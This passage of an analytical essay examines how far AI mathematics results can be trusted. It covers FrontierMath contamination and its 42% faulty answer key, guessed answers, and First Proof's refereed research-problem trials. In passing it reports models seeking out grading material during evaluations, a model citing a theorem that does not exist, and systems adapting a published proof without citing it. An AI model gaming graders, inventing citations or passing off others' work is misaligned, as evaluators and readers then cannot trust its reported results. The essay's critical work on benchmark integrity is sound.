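The same goes for a developer that buys thousands of imitation FrontierMath problems, or tries many training methods and keeps those that improve its FrontierMath score. Researchers call the second practice hill-climbing. A commenter under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* thought it likely that OpenAI was doing this "at least indirectly", but offered no direct evidence. Some of the resulting gain would be specific to the seen problems, but most would probably carry over to the held-out ones, which come from the same project and follow the same format. If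 a developer chose whichever of ten equally good variants scored highest on the seen problems, that variant's score would be only a few points higher on those problems than on the held-out ones, a gap far too small for a test of this size to detect.

OpenAI had the statements of all 53 held-out problems on Tiers 1–3. Preparing from those statements alone would raise the held-out score and hide part of the advantage on the seen problems, so the ten-point gap on these tiers could understate the help OpenAI's model received. Tier 4 is smaller but less affected by this problem.

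But Tier 4's 20 held-out problems were not completely secret either, because Epoch AI has to send a model the problem statements to test it on a company's servers. Before GPT-5.4 Pro's run, Epoch AI had sent Tier 4 to OpenAI's models at least six times: twice for GPT-5 Pro, once for GPT-5.2 Pro and three times for ordinary GPT-5.2 at different levels of effort. Epoch AI reported far more runs on Tiers 1–3, including 32 of GPT-5 and 16 of ChatGPT Agent.

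There is no public evidence that OpenAI collected problem statements from these runs, and it would have gained little from doing so on Tiers 1–3, where it already had them. But a stored run is more useful than a statement alone because it also contains the model's attempt, which is often right if the problem is solvable. Rival models used in a difference-in-differences comparison have the same exposure. Epoch AI ran Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy in their makers' web apps, so Google and xAI have also received the Tier 4 statements, but never the solutions.

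### Designs that close the gaps

If a tester randomly chooses which problems in each tier the developer may see, the seen and held-out problems can differ in difficulty only by chance, which Fisher's test already allows for. Epoch AI does not explain how it chose the held-out problems in any of its announcements of these results.

New problems give stronger protection because nobody can have prepared for them individually. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the topologist Joel Hass, Hass suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. No solution to the new version could have been in its training data, although the version was similar to the problem the model had just solved. First Proof (2026) gives AI systems new research problems to solve within a short testing window. Zhang and colleagues describe a design by Srivastava and colleagues that takes less work, in which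 a program generates a new version of each problem for every test and never reuses it. A model can't pass such a test by recalling memorised answers, but it can still apply memorised methods.

When a benchmark is public, dates can be used instead of random selection to separate seen problems from held-out ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT models' success on Codeforces programming problems and Project Euler mathematical puzzles released before and after the models' training ended. Success rates varied with a problem's release date and with its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, which the researchers consider strong evidence of contamination. Epoch AI plans to use dates in a similar way, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). As mathematicians and AI systems solve the benchmark's open problems, Epoch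 AI can drop those solved before a model's training ended and compare all the models on the rest.

Newer problems can also be harder, so splitting problems by date doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty. For example, because GPT-6 Astra might have learned about older software flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Astra's lead evidently did not depend on memorised flaws. But both models come from OpenAI and may have had similar exposure to the older flaws, so comparing them can't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar flaws and how much from harder tasks.

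Mistakes in a benchmark can expose memorised answers, because a model that has learned the answer key will sometimes repeat a wrong answer that correct reasoning would not produce. Epoch AI's notes on the original benchmark describe the reverse case. One public problem was misstated, and several models gave the right answer to the problem as printed instead of the answer Epoch AI expected, so they were clearly not reciting the key. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in June 2026. Where a correction changed the answer, Epoch AI could check whether OpenAI's earlier models had matched the old, wrong answer more often on seen problems than on held-out ones.

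Keeping the problem statements secret requires control over where the model runs. If a model's weights are downloadable, the tester can avoid its maker's servers. Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, another company's hosting service, "for data security", after checking on public benchmarks that the model performed equally well there. The service failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

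For closed models, the nearest equivalent is zero data retention, which means the company stores neither prompts nor outputs. OpenAI offers it to eligible customers for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic required every user of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms because they would have exposed its private puzzles. Epoch AI did test Fable 5, so unless it had negotiated an exception, Anthropic's servers held FrontierMath's private problem statements for a month.

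Testers still have to trust the company to honor its promise of zero data retention, since they cannot inspect its servers. The promise also does not protect problems they have already sent without it. The most secure arrangement would be to use new problems, send each one to all the competing models within the same few days under zero data retention, and then retire the problem.

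## Errors in the test and answers that can be guessed

Secrecy protects a benchmark from contamination, but it also means that few people can spot its mistakes. Even FrontierMath's public problems had few careful readers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts how its author took five minutes to notice that the first sample problem made no sense as printed, because of a garbled definition. The problem had been public for four months. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed and corrected the formula.

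When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but used 10% as a cautious figure. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but had people review them before it published new scores. It released the corrected version, v2, on 12 June and put the final share of faulty problems at 42%.

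| Part | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical". A problem can be faulty because its statement is ambiguous or misprinted, its answer key is wrong, or the grading program mishandles a correct answer. The remedy depends on the fault, as two Tier 4 repairs from January 2026 show. One problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI re-marked the old answers, and five OpenAI models gained a point. The other had an error in its statement, which made the old answers unusable, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

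Epoch AI found both faults while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. Testers have most reason to doubt the answer key when a strong new model disagrees with it, so correcting errors only as they are noticed will tend to raise the newest model's score unless the testers also regrade older models. A full audit is fairer because it covers every problem.

The repaired Tier 4 key is probably reliable. Claude Fable 5, whose developer did not have the solutions, matched 36 of the key's 41 private answers. Most of the answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a model would very rarely match a wrong one by accident.

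### How faulty problems distort a score

A simple formula shows what a bad key does:

observed score = (1 − e) × s + e × g,

where e is the share of faulty problems, s is the model's success rate on the sound ones, and g is how often it matches the key on the faulty ones. If e is 0.4 and g is zero, a perfect solver scores only 60%. Gaps shrink as well. Two models that solve 80% and 60% of the sound problems would score 48% and 36%, so a 20-point lead would look like 12.

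In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1–3. That is only about half of the available marks, but it may have been close to the highest score possible with the faulty answer key.

The last part of the formula shows how a faulty key could favour a model trained on it. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the sound problems, and one has also memorised the key's answers to a quarter of the faulty ones. That model would score 46% and the other 36%, and the ten-point lead would come entirely from wrong answers. Correcting the key would remove the lead, and might reverse it if the first model kept giving the answers it had memorised.

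OpenAI had the solutions to most of the old benchmark, so the correction tested whether its models had benefited from memorising wrong answers. If they had owed much of their standing to memorised errors, they should have fallen behind their rivals. Epoch AI reported that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of models stayed similar. A small advantage could still have gone unnoticed, since the gaps between models can change without changing their ranking.

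Models probably got credit on some faulty problems, though not necessarily through memorisation. By October 2025 they had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. The audit implies that at most 172 were sound. Either models had already solved almost every sound problem, or their answers had matched the answer key on some faulty ones. The second is more likely, because even Fable 5 missed 13% of the corrected problems the following June. A capable solver can sometimes work out what a misprinted problem was meant to ask. The person who wrote the garbled sample problem had heard that models tried approaches that gave roughly the right answer to the intended question.

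The audit also changes how to interpret some earlier findings about the limits of models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that all its models together would solve less than 70% of the problems, even with repeated runs. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were out of reach for models at the time. But more than 40% of the problems were faulty, so that group may have contained few sound ones. The ten problems that GPT-5 failed in 100 extra attempts each came from the 125 that no model had ever solved. Faulty problems were probably concentrated there, and extra attempts cannot help if the answer key is wrong.

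### Comparing scores from different versions

OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In June, after the correction, The Decoder gave the same model about 75%, citing Epoch AI's results. Comparing Fable 5's 88% with the April figure would suggest a lead of more than 50 points, but the lead on the corrected test was about 13.

The correction could explain most of the rise, but not all of it. OpenAI's 35.4% is 17 of the 48 private problems in the old version. The audit removed seven of the 48 and corrected at most 12 others. If GPT-5.5 had kept all 17 correct answers and also solved every corrected problem, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%. A score of about 75% means 30 or 31 correct answers, so the model must also have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had missed before. That could be due to luck, or to different settings, because Epoch AI ran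 the June tests at maximum reasoning effort.

The Decoder also compared Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5, to show how fast Anthropic's models had improved. It labelled Fable's score as v2 but gave no version for the Opus score. If the Opus score dates from early 2026, as the article implies, it must come from the old version, because the corrected one did not exist yet. The comparison would be sound only if Opus 4.5 was later rerun on the corrected version.

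But mixing versions could not have produced most of that jump. A score below 10% on the old Tier 4 means at most four correct answers. Even if Opus 4.5 had kept those four and solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 16 out of 41, or 39%. A couple of extra correct answers, as in GPT-5.5's case, would still leave it more than 40 points behind Fable 5. If it had solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the unchanged ones, it would have scored about 14%.

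According to the formula, correcting the key adds e × (s − g) to a score, so it adds most for models that already solved many of the sound problems. Comparing scores from different versions of the test therefore misleads little when the older model was weak and most when it was strong, which is also when the two models are most likely to have similar scores.

### Right answers without the intended work

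Even if the answer key has no errors, a correct answer shows only that the model found the right number. In van Doorn and Buzzard's *Proof or Bluff* (2025), a discussion among users of the proof language Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard relayed a colleague Daniel Litt's point that guessing an answer can be much easier than proving it. Buzzard compared FrontierMath's designers to people asking for an amazing compression algorithm, because they need one number to stand for a long piece of accurate reasoning. He thought the format made models look much better at mathematics than they were.

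A model can sometimes use a computer search to avoid the reasoning a problem was meant to test. A 2025 AIME problem asks how many ordered triples of positive integers, each at most 3⁶, have cubes that add up to a multiple of 3⁷. There are about 387 million triples, but a program can tally the remainders of the cubes and then run through only half a million pairs, looking up how many third numbers complete each one. The problem was one of four in its group of contests that no model had solved without tools, but Epoch AI points out in *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* that a Python script makes it easy. Epoch AI therefore objected when xAI published AIME scores that Grok 4 had obtained with Python. FrontierMath allows Python, but a search can still replace the theorem that the problem's author wanted the solver to find.

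Models also extrapolate from patterns. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a problem, adapted from a public sample, that depends on a formula from a 2020 paper. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by calculating the first few cases and guessing the general rule.

The same evaluation includes a more extreme case from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns containing hidden monsters, and it goes back to the start whenever it meets one. The problem asks how many attempts the snail needs to be certain of crossing, and the answer is surprisingly small, at 3. Deep Think answered 3 in four of ten tries, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and asserted that some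 third attempt must work, without describing one. Grading only the final answers would give it 40%, but an olympiad marker would have accepted none of the solutions. The problem was public before Deep Think's training ended, so the answer may have come from its training data rather than a guess.

Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* gives the most direct evidence about FrontierMath itself. Fourteen mathematicians read 29 of the reasoning traces from OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini, and one of them called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". Thirteen of the traces ended in a correct answer. In a substantial minority of those, the model essentially guessed the answer without all the intended reasoning, which Epoch AI calls "cheesing". In one, it formed a correct conjecture from informal experiments and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it.

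Most of the correct answers, though, did not rely on guesses or shortcuts. Grading only the final answer also gave no credit for some good work. About 18% of the wrong answers came from reasoning traces that were very close to a solution, including one on a partition problem where the model only had to add up numbers it had already found. OpenAI provided only some of its traces, so these proportions may not hold for the whole benchmark.

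### Familiar types of problem

A model can also do all the intended work on a problem without needing a new idea, because the problem is of a familiar type. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that many FrontierMath problems may be like this. One of Epoch AI's readers similarly remarked that an olympiad problem for eighth-graders that needs a new idea would arguably be harder for AI than counting points on a curve over a large finite field.

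The people who wrote the problems in Tiers 1–3 rated them from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity they required. Epoch AI found that Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24). Creativity mattered less (−0.09, not statistically significant). Epoch AI concluded that wider knowledge and more exact calculation best explained the model's progress. All three correlations are weak, partly because different writers apply such ratings differently. Errors in the old answer key would also have weakened them.

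It is hard to predict what will be familiar to a model. The essay gives the example of a grasshopper that jumps around the positive integers, landing on each exactly once. The problem is to determine whether its jumps can also have every possible length exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades solved it, but o3-mini repeatedly got even the yes-or-no answer wrong. A FrontierMath contributor replied that the problem was easy and could be solved by a standard method.

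### How well the design resists guessing

FrontierMath's guessproof rule and expert vetting offer some protection. Blind guessing should score almost nothing, even over many attempts, and a good problem, like the one about the Klein quartic, can't be solved by simple extrapolation. The person who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem says models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it.

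FrontierMath's problems are not equally well protected against guessing. Another contributor, commenting on the essay, noted that Litt had written about not fully taking in the guessproof requirement, and said they had designed all of their own problems around it. The audit also shows that expert vetting missed many errors, and it may have missed guessable answers too.

Reviews by the problems' authors suggest that by January 2026 guessing was not the main source of the best scores. The number theorist Ken Ono gave a GPT-5.2 solution a generally favourable review but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Jay Pantone judged the solutions to two of his problems valid, although both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. These reviews cover only a few solutions, and Epoch AI did not publish matching reviews of a rival's answers. If all models take shortcuts about equally often,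 the shortcuts inflate every score without changing the ranking. To find out whether the top-scoring model is just better at guessing, experts would have to compare its solutions with a rival's on the same problems.

### What to check in a published score

- **The version.** FrontierMath Tier 4 scores from before 12 June 2026 come from the old test. A precise percentage often gives the version away, because the number of private problems fell from 48 to 41.
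- **The treatment of errors.** After a correction, the tester should re-mark or rerun the older models as well as the new one. A corrected problem statement always requires a rerun.
- **Who ran and graded the test.** These can be different organisations. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath, for example, and Epoch AI graded the answers. Some models have sought out grading material during evaluations, so it also matters whether the tester kept the key out of reach.
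- **Whether anyone read the solutions.** The readers should include the problem's author or another specialist, and should report how many solutions they read and how they chose them.

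## Independent runs and expert grading of proofs

When examiners grade the whole argument, a lucky guess earns no credit. The USA Mathematical Olympiad requires a full proof for each of its six problems, which are worth seven marks each.

In spring 2025, Petrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT gave that year's new olympiad problems to leading reasoning models and had people with olympiad experience mark the results. These models did well on contests that ask only for a numerical answer, but on the olympiad Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model below 5%, or roughly two marks out of 42. Many of the solutions skipped essential steps or assumed what they had to prove. The Lean users' discussion *Proof or Bluff* took its title from this study.

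MathArena, the same team's evaluation project, repeated the evaluation on the 2026 problems, and GPT-5.4 scored about 95%. The papers may vary in difficulty from year to year, but not by enough to explain a change of that size. In early 2025, a high score on numerical answers was poor evidence that a model could write a proof. A year later, the best models could do both, so contest proofs did little to distinguish between them.

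### An open trial on research problems

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, moved the test to problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors have solved these problems but not yet published the solutions. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten in February 2026 with encrypted answers and gave anyone interested about a week to attempt them. Most were lemmas, intermediate results from larger papers, with proofs of about five pages or less. The organisers said the set was not a benchmark because ten questions were too few and they had no formal grading scheme.

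OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems and thought at least five had a high chance of being correct. At first it also believed its proof for Problem 2, but it changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. The company had misjudged that proof even though it has its own mathematicians.

It was also unclear how much of the work the model did itself. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it used "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, although the project's rules prohibited human mathematical input. OpenAI also said that for some problems people had picked the best of several attempts. Such a result is closer to pass@k than to a single attempt, with a person judging the attempts instead of an answer key.

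According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the entries together solved at least six of the ten problems, but some were nearly impossible to check. For the next batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

### How the second batch worked

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten new problems. According to *Nature*, it was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

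Each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. Contributors also wrote in advance what was new about the argument and how hard it had been to find, and promised not to work for AI companies during the project. In late April they tried their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with zero data retention and a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers later used.

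The organisers then ran every system on their own cloud servers. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs without human help. It could use only publicly available models, and the organisers would publish its code and logs. These rules exclude an unreleased model tuned for the test, like the version of o3 that nobody outside OpenAI could test on FrontierMath.

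Thirty referees met at Harvard in June. They knew they were reading AI solutions, but not which system had written which, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with those of animals. Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless**: any remaining disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions**: there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
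- **Major revisions**: the strategy may work, but repairing its execution would take significant effort.
- **Reject**: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The top two grades count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions matters most. The organisers told referees to treat a gap in a proof as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution.

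| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | itself, with one prompt per problem | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the plain model and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two that the plain model failed, Problems 3 and 5.

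ProofCouncil returned no answer to Problem 6 because errors on OpenAI's servers lasted past its time limit. The organisers thought it plausible that it would otherwise have produced a flawless proof, since it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, so the two systems did not get quite the same chance. The failure on Problem 6 may be why accounts of ProofCouncil's total differ. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best result as "six or seven", and First Proof later described nine passes as two more than in this batch, which implies seven.

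### What the referees caught

A program that checked only answers would have missed several of the failures. Problem 8 asks whether a certain symmetry extends from one mathematical structure to a larger one. The answer is yes, and three of the four systems appear to have argued for it, but none of them proved it. ProofCouncil's attempt relied on a statement that it attributed to the literature. The referees thought the statement was probably true, but nobody had published it, and proving it would take substantial work.

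On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, the same model cited a real result but treated it as true everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions whose total size is negligible. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would struggle to find this mistake. They also saw a general tendency to work through routine steps in great detail and then pass over the hardest one.

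Difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for the systems. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind Problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Guth had spent about two weeks, at a third of normal working time, on Problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. The comparison on Problem 6 favors the systems, because Greene and McCoy had to discover what was true, whereas the systems were given the statement to prove. Still, these results support the earlier doubt that FrontierMath's tiers measure difficulty for models.

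### A translated proof and a new one

Passing proofs can differ greatly in how much invention they involve. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had settled a question about Möbius bands, which are made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends. Schwartz proved that this is possible without stretching the paper or letting it pass through itself only if the strip is more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz had worked on it off and on for about four.

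For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper strip with a mesh of triangles that may change shape. The map must shorten each triangle's edge on the rim of the strip and lengthen the other two. The limit is still √3, but the published theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that lengths stay fixed, as they do in paper. Schwartz predicted that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that the published article was relevant, understand it and translate its argument to the mesh.

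Three systems followed Schwartz's argument. Its central step is to find two line segments across the strip that end up perpendicular and in the same plane, without crossing. The √3 then follows from plane geometry. ProofCouncil adapted parts of the paper line by line, including its terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness cited two much older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz only as background for the second half of its proof, although it was the first half that followed the paper.

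All three proofs passed with minor revisions, because under the rules a correct and comprehensible proof could not receive a lower grade, however bad its citations. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a human who submitted such work would have faced plagiarism charges.

Problem 2 is a new statement, but a problem that works the same way already has a published solution. Solving it still took skill, since the screening models had failed and Momus applied Schwartz's theorem where it does not hold. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could do the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. A pass is therefore good evidence that a system can find and adapt an argument, but weak evidence that it could have invented one. Some of the work in these solutions was original, though. The second half of the problem asks for an example just above the limit,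 and ProofCouncil built one from six triangles that surprised the referees.

The outcome was different for Problem 5, which concerns a heat equation with random noise and an extra force that acts only where the solution is exactly zero. The systems had to prove or disprove that the equation has at most one statistical equilibrium. Jonathan Mattingly, one of the three contributors, explained in advance that the force was too irregular for the classical methods. The contributors had spent four to five weeks on a proof that used a weaker, long-run version of one of those methods.

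ProofCouncil made a classical method work by using a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to show that the force has only a small effect. It could then treat the equation as a slight disturbance of the equation without the force, whose equilibrium is well understood, and compare the two using Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about random processes. The contributors had also needed estimates from a sewing lemma, but ProofCouncil used the lemma differently and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless.

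The proof combines published tools in a new way but does not introduce a new theory. It is still much better evidence of reasoning on unfamiliar problems than Problem 2 is. It is less clear what explains the success, because ProofCouncil relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which failed when the organisers gave it the same problem directly. ProofCouncil spent $313 on the problem, while the direct attempt cost $11.

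### The third batch

For the third batch, the organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026, again for 24 hours and without human help. Thirty reviewers graded the anonymised proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a plagiarised proof could no longer receive a respectable overall grade. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), correctness was scored from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models.

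| System | Models | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with some Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | itself, at maximum effort | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5, at high effort | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights | 0 |

The top three systems all used GPT-6 Astra, yet their totals range from four to nine. MerLean did worse than its base model alone. The table mostly reflects differences in software, so it is a poor ranking of models.

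The gap between OpenAI's seven and Anthropic's three should be read with similar care. The test included Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model closest to Astra on FrontierMath, only as one component of ProofCouncil. Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean ran with web search and the other two did not.

The new scoring may have affected Siege as well. It deducted points for wrong proofs, to encourage systems to withhold doubtful answers, and Siege withheld five, for which it scored zero. It passed three of the five it submitted, compared with seven of ten for Astra. Siege presumably withheld answers to the hardest problems, so its 60% pass rate on submitted proofs overstates its ability. But a count of passes treats a blank and a false proof alike, and a mathematician who has to check the output would much prefer the blank.

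ProofCouncil's lead over plain GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck. It passed three problems that Astra failed, and Astra passed one that ProofCouncil failed. If the two systems were equally good, four disagreements would split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time. ProofCouncil also cost far more, at $1,888 compared with $36 for Astra.

First Proof went further and concluded from Humanize's score of zero that the gap between open-weight and closed models is much wider in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. The reviewers' impressions support this, since they found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The zero alone is weaker evidence, because a system able to solve a quarter of such problems would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. The score also came from a single harness around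 a single model, and MerLean's result shows how much a harness can reduce a model's performance.

Citations improved but remained weak. Reviewers judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

### Why the batches don't add up to one test

The three batches differ in too many ways to combine into a test of 30 problems or to read as a trend.

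| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proof | about 5 pages | up to 8 pages | up to 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | participants | organisers | organisers |
| Human help during the run | possible | almost certainly none | none |
| Grading | informal discussion | four grades | scores from −1 to 1 |
| Penalty for a wrong proof | none | none | negative score |

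Also, no system took part unchanged in both batches. ProofCouncil kept its name but used newer models in October than in June. First Proof reports that OpenAI's model improved from five problems to seven. If GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra were equally good and the two batches equally hard, a difference at least that large would occur about half the time. Astra is probably better, since it achieved its result at less than a third of the cost on problems with longer human proofs, but the difference between the two totals is weak evidence of that.

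Comparisons within a batch are more reliable because every system faces the same problems, but ten problems are too few to settle much. In the second batch, ProofCouncil passed six problems and Momus passed one, which ProofCouncil also passed. If the two systems were equally good, all five problems on which they differed would favor the same system one time in 16, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Momus's developers also reported technical faults that corrupted parts of its run.

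### How far to trust the grades

Referees sometimes disagreed. One called ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 1 essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, but both verdicts counted as a pass. The referees also debated whether its attempt at Problem 8 deserved major revisions or rejection, either of which would have counted as a fail. Only one pass separated ProofCouncil from two other systems, so changing a single verdict between minor and major revisions could have produced a tie or doubled the lead.

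Problem 3 shows how much a pass can depend on judgment. The task is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The contributors could prove the inequality for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection, but it proved the inequality for two families of probabilities, one of them apparently new, and found counterexamples for most values above one third. The referees passed its answer with minor revisions. That seems fair, but a stricter panel could have decided that it left the question unanswered.

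Referees are also scarce. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". A language model would be a far cheaper referee, but *QEDBench* (2026) reports that the standard methods of grading with one agree poorly with experts on university-level proofs.

Jiang and colleagues later ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the second and third batches of First Proof and recorded passes on ten problems in the second and nine in the third. A language model accepted the proofs, one of the ten was only a partial result, and some searches continued after their original time limit. The researchers say that these outcomes are not comparable with referees' scores.

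It also shows how lenient a model can be when reviewing its own work. In one version of the system, the agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them, and they rejected three of 831. A separate model later rejected 20 of the 206 it re-examined, and one problem lost its "solved" label. So when a company or research group reports a First Proof score, it matters whether First Proof's own referees awarded it.

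First Proof publishes its problems, proofs, referee reports and logs, so outsiders can question any verdict. That is a large advantage over FrontierMath's private problems, but it makes each batch unsuitable for testing later models, which may have trained on the solutions. The project has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company owns the problems.

A less visible weakness comes from screening out problems that a particular model can solve. Suppose models A and B each solve 40 of 100 candidate problems, 25 of them in common. If the organisers drop every problem A solves, 60 remain. B can solve 15 of those and A none, so B leads by 25% to 0% although the models are equally good. In practice, A would solve a few of the remaining problems on a second try, but the comparison would still favour B.

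The second batch had a mild form of this problem. The screening included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside Momus, but not GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers could not get with zero data retention. Momus used a model that had already failed all ten problems, while the other three systems used one that had not been tested on them. The effect was probably small, since the ordinary GPT-5.5 had failed the same problems and the organisers discarded only two candidates at that stage, both because the answer followed from existing papers. In a test that discards many problems, organisers could avoid the bias by screening only with models from companies that are not competing, or measure it by also running every competitor on the discarded problems.

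## Performance on problems nobody had solved

First Proof's contributors withheld answers they already knew, whereas an open problem has no complete solution for a model to memorise, whatever material its developer bought or stored. A correct proof of an open problem therefore rules out memorised answers more firmly than success on a held-out set can. It also leaves little room for lucky guesses, because the model has to produce an argument or an object that others can check.

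This holds only if the problem really is open, which can be hard to establish.

### Problems that only looked open

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explained that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

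GPT-5's task was to find existing papers. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the researchers gave the model every problem marked open and told it to search for a solution despite the label. Some critics therefore went too far, such as Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. Some of the finds were impressive. The solution to Problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which relied on an earlier article in German.

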